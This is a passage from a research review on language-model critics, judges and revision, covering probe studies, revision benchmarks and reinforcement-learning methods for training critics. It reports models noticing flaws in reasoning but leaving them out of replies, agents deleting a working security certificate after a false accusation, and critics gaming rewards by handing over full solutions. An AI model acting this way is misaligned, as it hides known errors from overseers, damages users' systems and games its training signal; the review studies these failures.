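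*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tried this with 50 judge models on pairs in which the more attractive answer was the worse one. The judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, and the probes were right 84.6% of the time. Much of that lead came from superficial clues, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 80% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes were still right 68.6% of the time.

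On the difficult questions in JudgeBench, however, the probes were right 54.8% of the time and the judges 54.5%, with both answer orders taken into account, so there seems to have been little hidden information to recover from these judges. The probes also had no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two judges score single summaries on four criteria. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, a probe agreed with experts better than the judge's own score did. Unlike the judges, the probes had been trained on the experts' ratings. Using similar training to adjust the judges' scores reduced the difference but did not remove it.

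These studies measured verdicts and scores, so they don't show that a written critique would have left out the same information. Probes can also mislead. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten visible features, such as length and format, were better than probes at predicting whether a small model's conclusions were correct. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a probe could detect corrupted text in a model's input almost perfectly but could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

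Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a more direct sign that models can detect errors they don't mention. They inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's reasoning and let it continue. In one case the reasoning ended with a wrong total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18, without acknowledging any error. On school mathematics problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 recovered this way in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the mistake in words in fewer than 6%.

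The models may have solved the problem again, but they still recovered when they could not see the question. A bigger limitation is that silent recovery fell to at most 1.9% of cases when the models made the mistakes themselves.

Sometimes a model mentions a flaw while reasoning but leaves it out of its reply. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models flawed questions, such as one about human anatomy accompanied by a geometric diagram. Five reasoning models noted the flaw in 47% of cases while reasoning but reported it in only 28%. The share of noted flaws left out of the reply ranged from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao Seed 1.6. The models were not asked for a critique, and they might have reported many of these flaws if asked directly.

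### What a clean critique tells an evaluator

A critic may detect a serious flaw without reporting it, but a clean critique, meaning one that raises no serious complaint, is still some evidence that the answer is sound. Suppose 30% of answers have a serious flaw, and a critic describes it in 60% of those cases and never invents one. After a clean critique, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 30% to about 15%. If the critic instead describes only 20% of serious flaws, the chance falls only to about 26%. An evaluator therefore needs to know the critic's recall on similar answers before treating a clean critique as approval.

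Asking the model for a detection score along with its critique takes little extra compute, since it only has to give a probability. If the score suggests a flaw and the critique reports none, the evaluator can request more critiques or read the answer more closely. The score alone doesn't establish that there is a flaw, because it may reflect writing style. A reassuring score can also be wrong. McAleese and colleagues' critics caught bugs in programs that the detector had misjudged with high confidence.

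## Do critiques help a model revise its answer?

A model writes an answer, receives a critique of it, and then writes a new answer. This process can repeat for several rounds. In self-critique, the model writes the critique itself. The critique can also come from another model, or from a source known to be correct, such as a program that counts the words in a paragraph.

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask why a model that knows where its answer goes wrong didn't give the right answer in the first place. Self-critique could still help because recognizing an error can be easier than avoiding it, as Saunders and colleagues had argued in 2022.

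In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), one model alternates between critiquing and revising its answer, without further training. This improved performance on various tasks, according to *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision without outside feedback could turn a right answer into a wrong one, according to Farrag's summary. The two claims are compatible, since revision may improve a piece of writing but damage a solution to a mathematics problem.

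### Fixing and spoiling

Even on a single task, the same revision step can help one model and harm another. Suppose a model gets a share p of its answers right. Revision fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Then

new accuracy = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose revision fixes 25% of wrong answers (f) and spoils 10% of right ones (s). These rates are invented. If 60 of 100 answers are right before revision, it fixes 10 and spoils six, so accuracy rises to 64%. If 80 are right, it fixes five and spoils eight, so accuracy falls to 77%. Accuracy stays the same when the share of answers that are right before revision, p, equals f / (f + s), which is about 71% here.

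More rounds of revision don't change the break-even point as long as the two rates stay the same. A second round would take the first model from 64% to about 67% and the second from 77% to about 75%, and further rounds would move both closer to 71%. In practice the rates will probably change, because models tend to fix the easiest mistakes first.

To show that the critique caused a gain, a test also has to include a comparison in which the model revises without a critique, or writes several answers and keeps the best.

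### Critiques against a second attempt

Saunders and colleagues made both comparisons with their summaries. Revisions guided by critiques appeared to beat direct revisions, which were written without a critique, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. The model wrote only one direct revision in that comparison. When it wrote eight and kept the one with the best detection score, the result was about as good as using the best critique, and possibly better. Choosing among eight new summaries was also competitive.

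Small models gained almost nothing from either kind of revision. In the main comparison, the researchers kept a revision only if it beat the original on the model's detection score. Without this check, small models did exceptionally badly when revising from critiques.

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison in their benchmark, JETTS, using judge models from 2024 and tasks in mathematics, code and instruction following. A judge scored and critiqued an answer, the model that wrote it could revise it, and the process repeated up to nine times. The judge then picked the best of all the versions. They compared this with reranking (Best-of-N), in which the same judge picked the best of ten answers.

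Revision counted as useful only if it beat both reranking and the model's ordinary single answer. The researchers divided the score after revision by each of the other two scores and kept the lower ratio. For example, if the ordinary answer scores 50%, reranking 55% and revision 52%, the ratios are 1.04 and 0.95, so revision gets 0.95. The table also shows how much reranking by each judge helped, on a scale where 0 matches the ordinary answer and 1 means always picking the best of the ten answers.

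| Judge | Reranking | Revision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 |

No judge reached 1. Revision did worst on instruction-following, where it lost up to 10%. Reranking helped most there, so revision faced a harder comparison than in mathematics, where reranking helped less, or in code, where reranking mostly did harm. Themis ranked highest for the same reason. It was the worst at picking answers, so its revisions only had to beat the ordinary answer.

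Keeping the lower of two ratios makes revision look slightly worse than it is, because chance will often push one of them below 1. But judging by the averages for each dataset, revision didn't clearly beat both alternatives on any of the eight.

The critiques seem to be part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that judges gave high scores to answers with real mistakes because the answers were easy to follow. Judges also criticized minor points of style in correct answers, and the revision sometimes made the answer wrong. Most models revised only a few times. Llama 3.1 8B revised the most, but the judge still chose the original answer most often.

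A more direct test is to keep the revision step and remove the critique. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small Qwen models on five mathematics tests. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem and put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction. The final answer was the most common one among the eight. In the version without critiques, the model corrected each rewritten solution directly. The averages in the table are calculated from the published scores.

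| Method | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over eight solutions | 39.0% | 13.2% |
| Revision without critiques, then vote | 42.7% | 21.9% |
| Revision with critiques, then vote | 44.6% | 25.7% |

Roughly two thirds of the improvement came without critiques. On individual tests, the critiques added 0 to 6.7 points, but the largest gain was only two more problems on a test of 30. On the biggest test, which had 500 problems, they added 1.2 points for the larger model and 2.4 for the smaller one.

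Using critiques also took more computation. Each solution took 13 steps with critiques, nine without them, and one under plain voting. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions but not the computation, so a vote over about 100 solutions might have narrowed the gap.

### Judging a critique by the correction

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses revision to measure the quality of critiques. A model writes a critique and a corrected answer together, and the critique gets credit only if the corrected answer is right. The paper also examined an older benchmark that counted a critique as good if it correctly said whether the original answer was right. People judged 32% of the critiques that passed this test to be poor, which is another case of spurious correctness.

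The eight tests cover mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The models critiqued their own answers and, separately, a set of other models' answers, half of which were correct.

| Model | Answering directly | After critiquing its own answer | After critiquing another model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
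| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique made five of the six models worse. Most of the decline came from two sets of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o, for instance, lost 10.0 points on one set and 17.4 on the other, while its scores on the five mathematics tests changed by no more than 2.3 points.

The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, but its gain is doubtful. On a college mathematics test, its score rose from 20.1%, half the other models' first scores, to 44.1% after self-critique. It also gained 19.4 points on a set of science questions where its first score was unusually low. These first scores may have been low because the grader could not read the format of some answers. On the other six tests, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points.

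Tang and colleagues compare the last column with 50%, the share of supplied answers that were already right, and every model exceeded it. A stricter baseline is each model's own accuracy when it answers the same questions directly. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini beat that baseline when given another model's answer to critique.

That comparison also shows a weakness in scoring critiques by the corrections that follow them. On easy mathematics, the models corrected most of the wrong answers they were given, but they could solve over 89% of those problems on their own. A model may ignore the supplied answer, solve the problem afresh and get credit for a critique that didn't help. The researchers adjusted their instructions and added a check to discourage this.

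### When the feedback is correct

All these critics could miss a flaw or invent one. To find out what models can do with better feedback, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1 checked the answers against these lists, and an answer passed only if it met every requirement.

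Without feedback, none of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points from four opportunities to revise. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had failed, most large models improved greatly. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%, compared with 20.8% when it revised without feedback. Smaller models gained less, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%.

For two models, the researchers also tested an intermediate condition, supplying the whole checklist without saying which requirements the answer had failed.

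| After four opportunities to revise | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, for comparison | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| No feedback | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Whole checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Only the failed requirements | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can revise but struggle to identify what needs fixing. In a further test, the models received feedback on only half of the requirements. They addressed that half but made little progress on the rest.

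However, the checklist does more than point out flaws. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a requirement may reveal part of the solution. The checklist also states what the grader wants, which even a careful reader of an essay question might not guess. A model that saw the checklist before writing its first answer might have passed far more often without revising. The gain therefore overstates how much of the difficulty lies in finding mistakes.

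*RefineBench* also provides measured rates for the fix-and-spoil formula. In its first revision, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 1.4% of all items and spoiled 2.6%. The items seem to be individual requirements, since 45.3% were right at first but only 8.1% of whole answers passed. The model therefore fixed 2.6% of the wrong items and spoiled 5.7% of the right ones. At those rates, revision breaks even when initial accuracy is about 31%. In the next round, the model fixed 8.1% of all items and spoiled 19.1%. It also reasoned much less after its first answer. In one example, it tried several approaches at first, but by the third turn it only confirmed that its solution was consistent.

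Even exact feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation and, for length, the number of words to add or remove. The models could revise up to eight times.

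Average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Model size predicted success poorly, as Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% while Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%.

Some models might have done better only because they started with better drafts. To rule this out, the researchers gave different models the same drafts on 240 of the exact-length tasks. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM-4 succeeded 8.3% of the time. Across six such comparisons, Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points, and it did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

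The researchers then kept a draft fixed and varied only the number of words they asked the model to add or remove. Each model had its own pattern of errors. Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when asked to cut and added too few when asked to expand. For any request between removing 10 words and adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero. In failed runs, models also often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier conversation changed how often they stopped repeating drafts but didn't reliably improve the final result.

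Models' difficulty in using feedback is not limited to word counts. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study, Feedback Friction, in which models kept giving wrong answers even after critiques by a critic that had seen the right answer. Word counting is still an unusual test, because a model that is bad at it may be able to repair a faulty argument, and the feedback gives the size of the error without saying which words to change.

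### Experts' critiques and experts' votes

Most real critiques fall between a model's guess and a program's exact report. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) tested whether experts' written comments improve a revision more than their votes do. In the study, 411 finance professionals each chose the best of three AI-written answers to a question about companies, wrote what they liked about it, and suggested improvements.

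A language model then revised the answers in two ways. One revision used a summary of the written comments. The other used only the winning and losing answers, labeled as such, so the model had to infer what made the winner better. Another 100 professionals rated the winning answers and both revisions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which.

| Version | Average rating | Questions on which it rated highest |
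|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 18 of 50 |
| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 10 of 50 |
| Revised from critiques | 7.33 | 22 of 50 |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original, but the 0.04-point difference between them was not significant. The comments may have had too little detail to give critiques much of an advantage. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and nearly a third were blank or had five words or fewer.

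The two methods seemed to have different strengths. Revisions based on critiques had better structure and more field-specific detail. Revisions based on votes were better at cutting irrelevant material. In one case, the vote-based revision reduced an answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique-based revision kept much of the digression.

The study did not include a revision made without comments or votes, so both revisions may have improved mostly because a language model can tidy up a business brief without help. The raters also judged how useful the answers seemed, and Ling and colleagues warn that revision can introduce made-up facts.

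The weakest original answers gained up to four points after revision, while those rated 9 or 10 lost an average of 2.2. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, since an answer that was rated too generously at first will tend to score lower after revision. But the researchers also found that revision had restructured some strong answers unnecessarily and made them less specific.

They suggest revising only answers that seem to need it. The invented rates from earlier show why this could work. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a check picks out 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. Revising those 26 would fix 3.5 answers and spoil 1.2 on average, raising accuracy to 82.3%, whereas revising all 100 lowered it to 77%.

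### When the critique is wrong

Revision can also make a correct answer wrong when a model accepts a false critique. In Farrag's study, code reviewers proposed fixes for programs they had wrongly rejected. Of the fixes to programs still labeled correct after a final check, 28.9% failed the tests or did not run.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied false accusations against AI agents, which can change files and settings directly. In each of their 365 tasks, the agent started with correct work, either its own or work it had taken over. A message or file then blamed that work for a later problem without saying what to change. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but could not access the facts needed to settle whether it was at fault. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

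In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent found that no replacement was available and recognized that removing the certificate would cut off secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway. The researchers measured the harm by replaying 60 connection attempts, all of which succeed with the certificate and fail without it.

The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then act on it. Stronger models often damaged work even after finding the evidence that supported it, so being better at finding relevant facts did not prevent the damage. Agents were also more likely to damage work they had just finished than work that came with saved evidence.

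These rates don't show how often an ordinary critique would do harm, because every accusation was false, the agents could not check any of them immediately, and many came with added pressure, such as an appeal to authority. A critic with good precision would make far fewer false claims, and an agent that can run a test can reject some of them. A safeguard that monitored the agents for signs of trouble as they worked reduced the measured harm by 74%.

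### Finding, describing or acting on the flaw

When a model critiques its own answer, the main limit seems to be its ability to find the flaw. In *RefineBench*, even the strongest models barely improved their answers when revising without feedback, but improved them greatly once they knew which requirements they had failed. In a 2023 study that Tang and colleagues cite, models also often could not find errors in reasoning but could correct them once shown where they were. Neither result covers the newest models, which may be better at finding their own mistakes.

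A model's ability to act on feedback also limits how well it revises, though mostly for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had little trouble acting on exact feedback about countable requirements, succeeding on at least 98.8% of each kind of task that Jiang and colleagues set. A vague critique of an argument leaves the model with more to work out. A model should also leave its answer alone when the critique is wrong, and in the false-accusation tests even strong models often failed to do that.

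The evidence is weakest on whether describing the flaw helps, because none of these experiments kept the flaw the same and varied only how well the critique explained it. In the two closest comparisons, written critiques added little. Revisions based on experts' comments were no better on average than revisions based on their votes, and removing the written self-critique from Bilal and colleagues' method lowered scores by two to four points on average. But the experts' comments were short and the self-critiques came from small models, so a precise description of a real flaw could still help much more.

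## Can models be trained to give better critiques and to learn from them?

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques. Rewarding a critic when its critiques lead to better revisions takes less human work, because nobody has to read the critiques. Researchers can also train the model that writes the answers on its own improved revisions.

In an early example, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (*RL4F*, 2023) wanted to improve the answers of GPT-3, which they could not retrain, so they trained a critic less than a two-hundredth of its size. They first trained the critic to imitate existing critiques, then used reinforcement learning to train it to critique GPT-3's answers. For planning and summarizing, the reward was the word overlap between GPT-3's revision and a reference answer. The revisions scored up to 10% higher, in relative terms, than those based on critiques from other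 methods.

Word overlap is a crude reward because it gives low scores to good revisions that use different words from the reference, and high scores to false critiques that push GPT-3 towards the reference's wording. Much of the later work uses tasks where a program can check the revision.

### Training a critic on code

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for programming problems with a method they call CTRL. The generator, which writes and revises the programs, stayed fixed throughout. Both models started from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Training had two stages:

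1. The model writes critiques with the results of the tests in front of it, including error messages. It then learns to write the same critiques without seeing the results.
2. The critic writes several critiques of one program, and the generator revises the program once for each. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it does not. As in EnGRICH, training favours critiques that score above the group's average.

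The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems. All figures are shares of the whole set.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
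| CTRL, both stages | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| CTRL, both stages, five rounds of revision | 9.21% | 0.85% | 16.24% |

The second stage raised the share of problems solved by 3.4 points, about two thirds of which came from breaking fewer correct programs. The critic's advice still broke about 11% of the programs that were correct at first (0.85% of all problems), down from 38% after the first stage alone.

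One round of revision with the trained critic fixed about 5% of wrong programs and spoiled 11% of correct ones. By the fix-and-spoil formula, revision at those rates would help only generators that solved less than about 32% of the problems unaided. But the rates depend on the problems. On MBPP+, an easier set where the generator initially solved 77.8%, the critic's advice spoiled less than 2% of correct programs, and accuracy rose by one percentage point.

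The critic also helped a stronger generator. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the CodeContests problems by itself, 23.0% after one critique and 25.5% after five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, one critique from the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score only from 32.3% to 33.4%, while a critique from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder raised it to 35.4%.

Xie and colleagues also found some evidence that describing a flaw helps. When the generator received only the raw test results, it solved 8.97% of the CodeContests problems after revision. When Qwen2.5-Coder first turned the same results into a critique, the generator solved 11.76%, and no correct programs became incorrect. The extra reasoning used to write the critique may explain part of the difference.

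One side effect of using the trained critic was more timeouts. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with its help ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts.

### Judging an answer and helping to fix it

A critic needs to tell whether an answer is right and give feedback that helps fix a wrong one. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call these skills discriminability and helpfulness in *Critique-RL*. They found that rewarding the critic only for the revised answer can improve helpfulness while leaving discriminability poor.

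The researchers first tried three rewards on school mathematics problems. The first was 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one. The second equaled the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision. The third was 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a correct one.

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It protected right answers but led to few corrections. This similarity is expected, because for any given first answer the two rewards differ by a constant and so rank critiques in the same order. With the last reward, the critic became too aggressive, so the model corrected more wrong answers but also made more right ones wrong. In every case, the critic got better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognizing the other.

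A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of a group of answers are right, but the critic can't tell which. If the critic approves an answer, the model leaves it alone. If the critic objects, the model fixes 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the right ones. Under the first reward, the average is 0.70 for approving and 0.61 for objecting, so the critic learns to approve. Under the last, the average is 0.14 for approving and about 0.22 for objecting, so it learns to object. In both cases, the critic can increase its reward without getting better at judging answers.

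CTRL's results fit this pattern. The first stage, in which the critic learned from test results, raised a combined score for recognizing passing and failing programs from 61.2% to 68.6%. Reinforcement learning on revisions then raised it only to 69.1%.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards the critic only for correctly judging whether the first answer is right. The second rewards it for correct revisions and correct verdicts, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table gives results with Qwen 2.5 7B as both the answering model and the starting point for the critic. "Verdicts" means the share of first answers that the critic judged correctly.

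| Critic's training | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | GSM8K, after revision | GSM8K, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – | 63.4% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| CTRL's method | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

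On average, Critique-RL raised accuracy by 9.0 points and CTRL's method raised it by 5.1. Rewarding correct verdicts may matter more than dividing training into stages. With a smaller model on MATH, the full Critique-RL method reached 48.6%. Skipping the first stage but keeping both rewards in the second gave 47.6%, while removing the second stage's safeguards for discriminability gave 47.3%.

The gain doesn't seem to come only from making more attempts at the answer. The 7B answering model, trained directly by reinforcement learning, scored 49.8% on MATH with one answer and 56.8% with a vote over 12 answers. Critique-RL scored 58.4% with one answer, one critique and one revision. A model trained to correct itself without a separate critic scored 56.5%.

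The benefit was smaller for a stronger answering model. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the 7B critic raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 79.1% to 80.3%, or about six more problems solved.

The researchers also had GPT-4o grade 600 of the critiques against reference solutions, and it rated 93.3% as high-quality. But all 600 had led to a successful correction, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of critiques that hadn't.

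*RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for accurate judgement and successful revision, in mathematics. *ProCrit* (2026) uses the same combination for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, and treats feedback that brings no visible improvement as neutral.

### Training the model that answers

Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers can stall on hard problems because, as with EnGRICH, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Critique-GRPO, the method in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses critiques to overcome this.

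If all the model's attempts at a question fail, it receives a critique of each attempt and uses it to revise that attempt. The method then adds some of the revisions to the original attempts, choosing correct ones where possible. If it adds one correct revision to seven failures, the average reward is 1/8, so the revision scores 0.875 above average and each failure 0.125 below. The model learns to produce the revision from the original question alone, so it needs no critic after training. Training also gives extra weight to words in the revision that the model would have been unlikely to write.

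The researchers compared three kinds of critique. The shortest is only a statement that the solution is incorrect. Another adds the correct final answer. The longest, which GPT-4o wrote in the main experiments, goes through the solution step by step.

Three kinds of feedback were first tested on questions that a trained Qwen 2.5 7B had failed in all four attempts, about 29% of its training questions. When told only that its solution was wrong, the model revised it correctly on 7.1% of these questions. Adding the correct answer made almost no difference (6.9%), but step-by-step critiques raised the share to 55.4%.

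The next table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge after training.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Numerical rewards only (GRPO) | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Numerical rewards only (Dr. GRPO, a later version) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, with the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
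| Critique-GRPO, step by step | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Step-by-step critiques beat the better of the two numerical methods by 4.4 and 3.8 points. However, much of this lead comes from two small mathematics contests, of 40 and 30 questions. On the other six tests, the average gain was about 1.0 point for Qwen 2.5 and 1.7 for Qwen3.

The critiques also account for less of the gain than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method to Dr. GRPO one at a time, learning from one random revision per question added 0.6 points, choosing correct revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. The extra weight applies only to revisions, so the critiques may still be necessary. Applying the same weighting to correct answers from extra attempts made without critiques could test this.

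The distillation objection applies here too, because GPT-4o's step-by-step critiques may contain part of the solution. The best evidence against the objection is that Qwen3 8B did almost as well when it critiqued itself, averaging 68.1%.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a model to give, on its first attempt, the answers it would give after feedback. Unlike these two methods, *ReCrit* (2026) aims to teach the model which critiques to accept. It randomly gives the model opposing, neutral or supportive comments on its answers to science questions. A reward based only on the final answer would score a model that drops a right answer under criticism the same as one that was wrong all along. ReCrit scores these cases differently, and also separates real corrections from answers that were right from the start. This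 addresses the problem Mao and colleagues found when agents damaged correct work after false accusations.

### Tasks without a right answer

Most of these results depend on tests or known answers. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that critiques based on tool output similarly work only where something can verify the result. For essays and summaries, another model usually has to decide whether the revision is better.

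*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques whose revisions are preferred to the original answers, and reports gains in dialogue, summarization and question answering as well as mathematics and code. Xi and colleagues tried Critique-RL on news summaries, using a reward model's scores instead of checking against a correct answer. The average score was 19.7 without a critic, 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with a trained one. Since the same reward model was used to train the critic and score the results, the critic may have learned what that model scores highly.

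*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test on open-ended writing. To avoid rewarding critiques that the model ignored, it uses a reward called TAISCORE. A judge model reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. The judge considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the criticized part improves, and whether the revision still fits the task.

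The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with this reward. They then gave Qwen3 8B different kinds of feedback on the same first answers, which had averaged 72.33 on the WritingBench test.

| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different answer | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| Critique by an untrained 120B model | 73.82 | 1.49 |
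| Critic rewarded only for the quality of the critique | 74.23 | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded only for the revision | 74.44 | 2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAISCORE | 75.11 | 2.78 |

Unlike the studies of reward models, this experiment includes a control in which the critique was written for another answer. The mismatched critique helped less than no critique. So about 1.8 of the 2.78 points depend on what the critique says about the particular answer, and the rest could come from revising alone.

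The advantage over a critic rewarded only for the revision is smaller, at 0.67 points. It shrank further when Kim and colleagues used each critic to produce training data for Qwen3 8B, which scored 75.96 with data from the TAISCORE critic and 75.63 with data from the critic trained on the simpler reward. Retraining the critic as the model improved raised the score to 76.72.

Critics also worked better when they had trained with the model they would later advise. Qwen3 8B reached 75.96 with data from its own critic, but 74.62 with data from a critic trained to help the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. In a separate comparison of untrained models, a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average these critiques brought little extra improvement. Using a larger model to do the revising helped much more.

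All these scores come from language models. As a check, three university students compared answers to 50 writing prompts without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the model trained with TAISCORE to the original on 42 prompts, with five ties. They also preferred it to the model trained with the 120B critic, by 35 to seven. They did not compare it with the model whose critic had been rewarded only for revisions, so there is no human evidence that the more elaborate reward works better.

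### Does the critic describe the flaw or give the answer?

A critic rewarded for the final result can take a shortcut by solving the problem itself and telling the other model what to write. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*.

Their method, Caddie, trains a critic to advise an agent partway through a task. The researchers stop the agent at a random point and have the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continues from that point once with each piece of advice, and the critic's reward depends on whether the agent eventually succeeds.

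Training the critic worked well on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The trained critic raised the success rate of a Qwen3 4B agent from 21.6% to 46.9%, while the same critic without training raised it only to 23.3%. Training the agent itself gave a similar result, 49.7%, and adding a critic trained for that agent raised success to 63.6%. The first critic also raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a much larger model it had never trained with, from 38.6% to 51.0%. When larger agents had to search Wikipedia, they gained only 0.8 to 6.2 percentage points.

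On step-by-step mathematics, however, the critic began supplying complete solutions after a few hundred training steps. Polezhaev and colleagues explain that the reward encourages this. A correct solution always succeeds if the agent copies whatever it is given, so advice that leaves the agent some work can't do better. For example, if general advice leads to success 70% of the time and the critic can solve 80% of the problems itself, the critic gets a higher average reward by giving its solutions.

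Using tools makes the shortcut harder, because the critic may not yet have the information it needs, but the shortcut is still possible. In one example, an agent had already found the research paper title it was looking for, and the critic told it to return that title as its final answer. The advice was useful, since the agent might otherwise have kept searching, but it stated the answer without describing any flaw.

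A critic that supplies its own solution may be fine for someone who only wants a correct answer, but a human evaluator can find a full solution much harder to check than one stated flaw. Such a critic can also do little to help a model that is better at solving problems. CTRL's results on CodeContests are encouraging because its critic probably did more than hand over its own solutions. The critic started from a model that solved about 8% of the problems, yet it helped GPT-4o, which solved 21%.

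Researchers have tried two ways to discourage the shortcut. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics only on high-level critiques, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher. The critics raised six coding agents' share of solved software problems by 5.6% to 16.0%. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) penalizes a model that rewrites questions instead of critiquing answers. The penalty applies if the rewriting makes the correct answer much easier for another model to predict. A penalty like this would be harder to set for a critic, because an accurate description of a flaw should also make the correct answer easier to predict.

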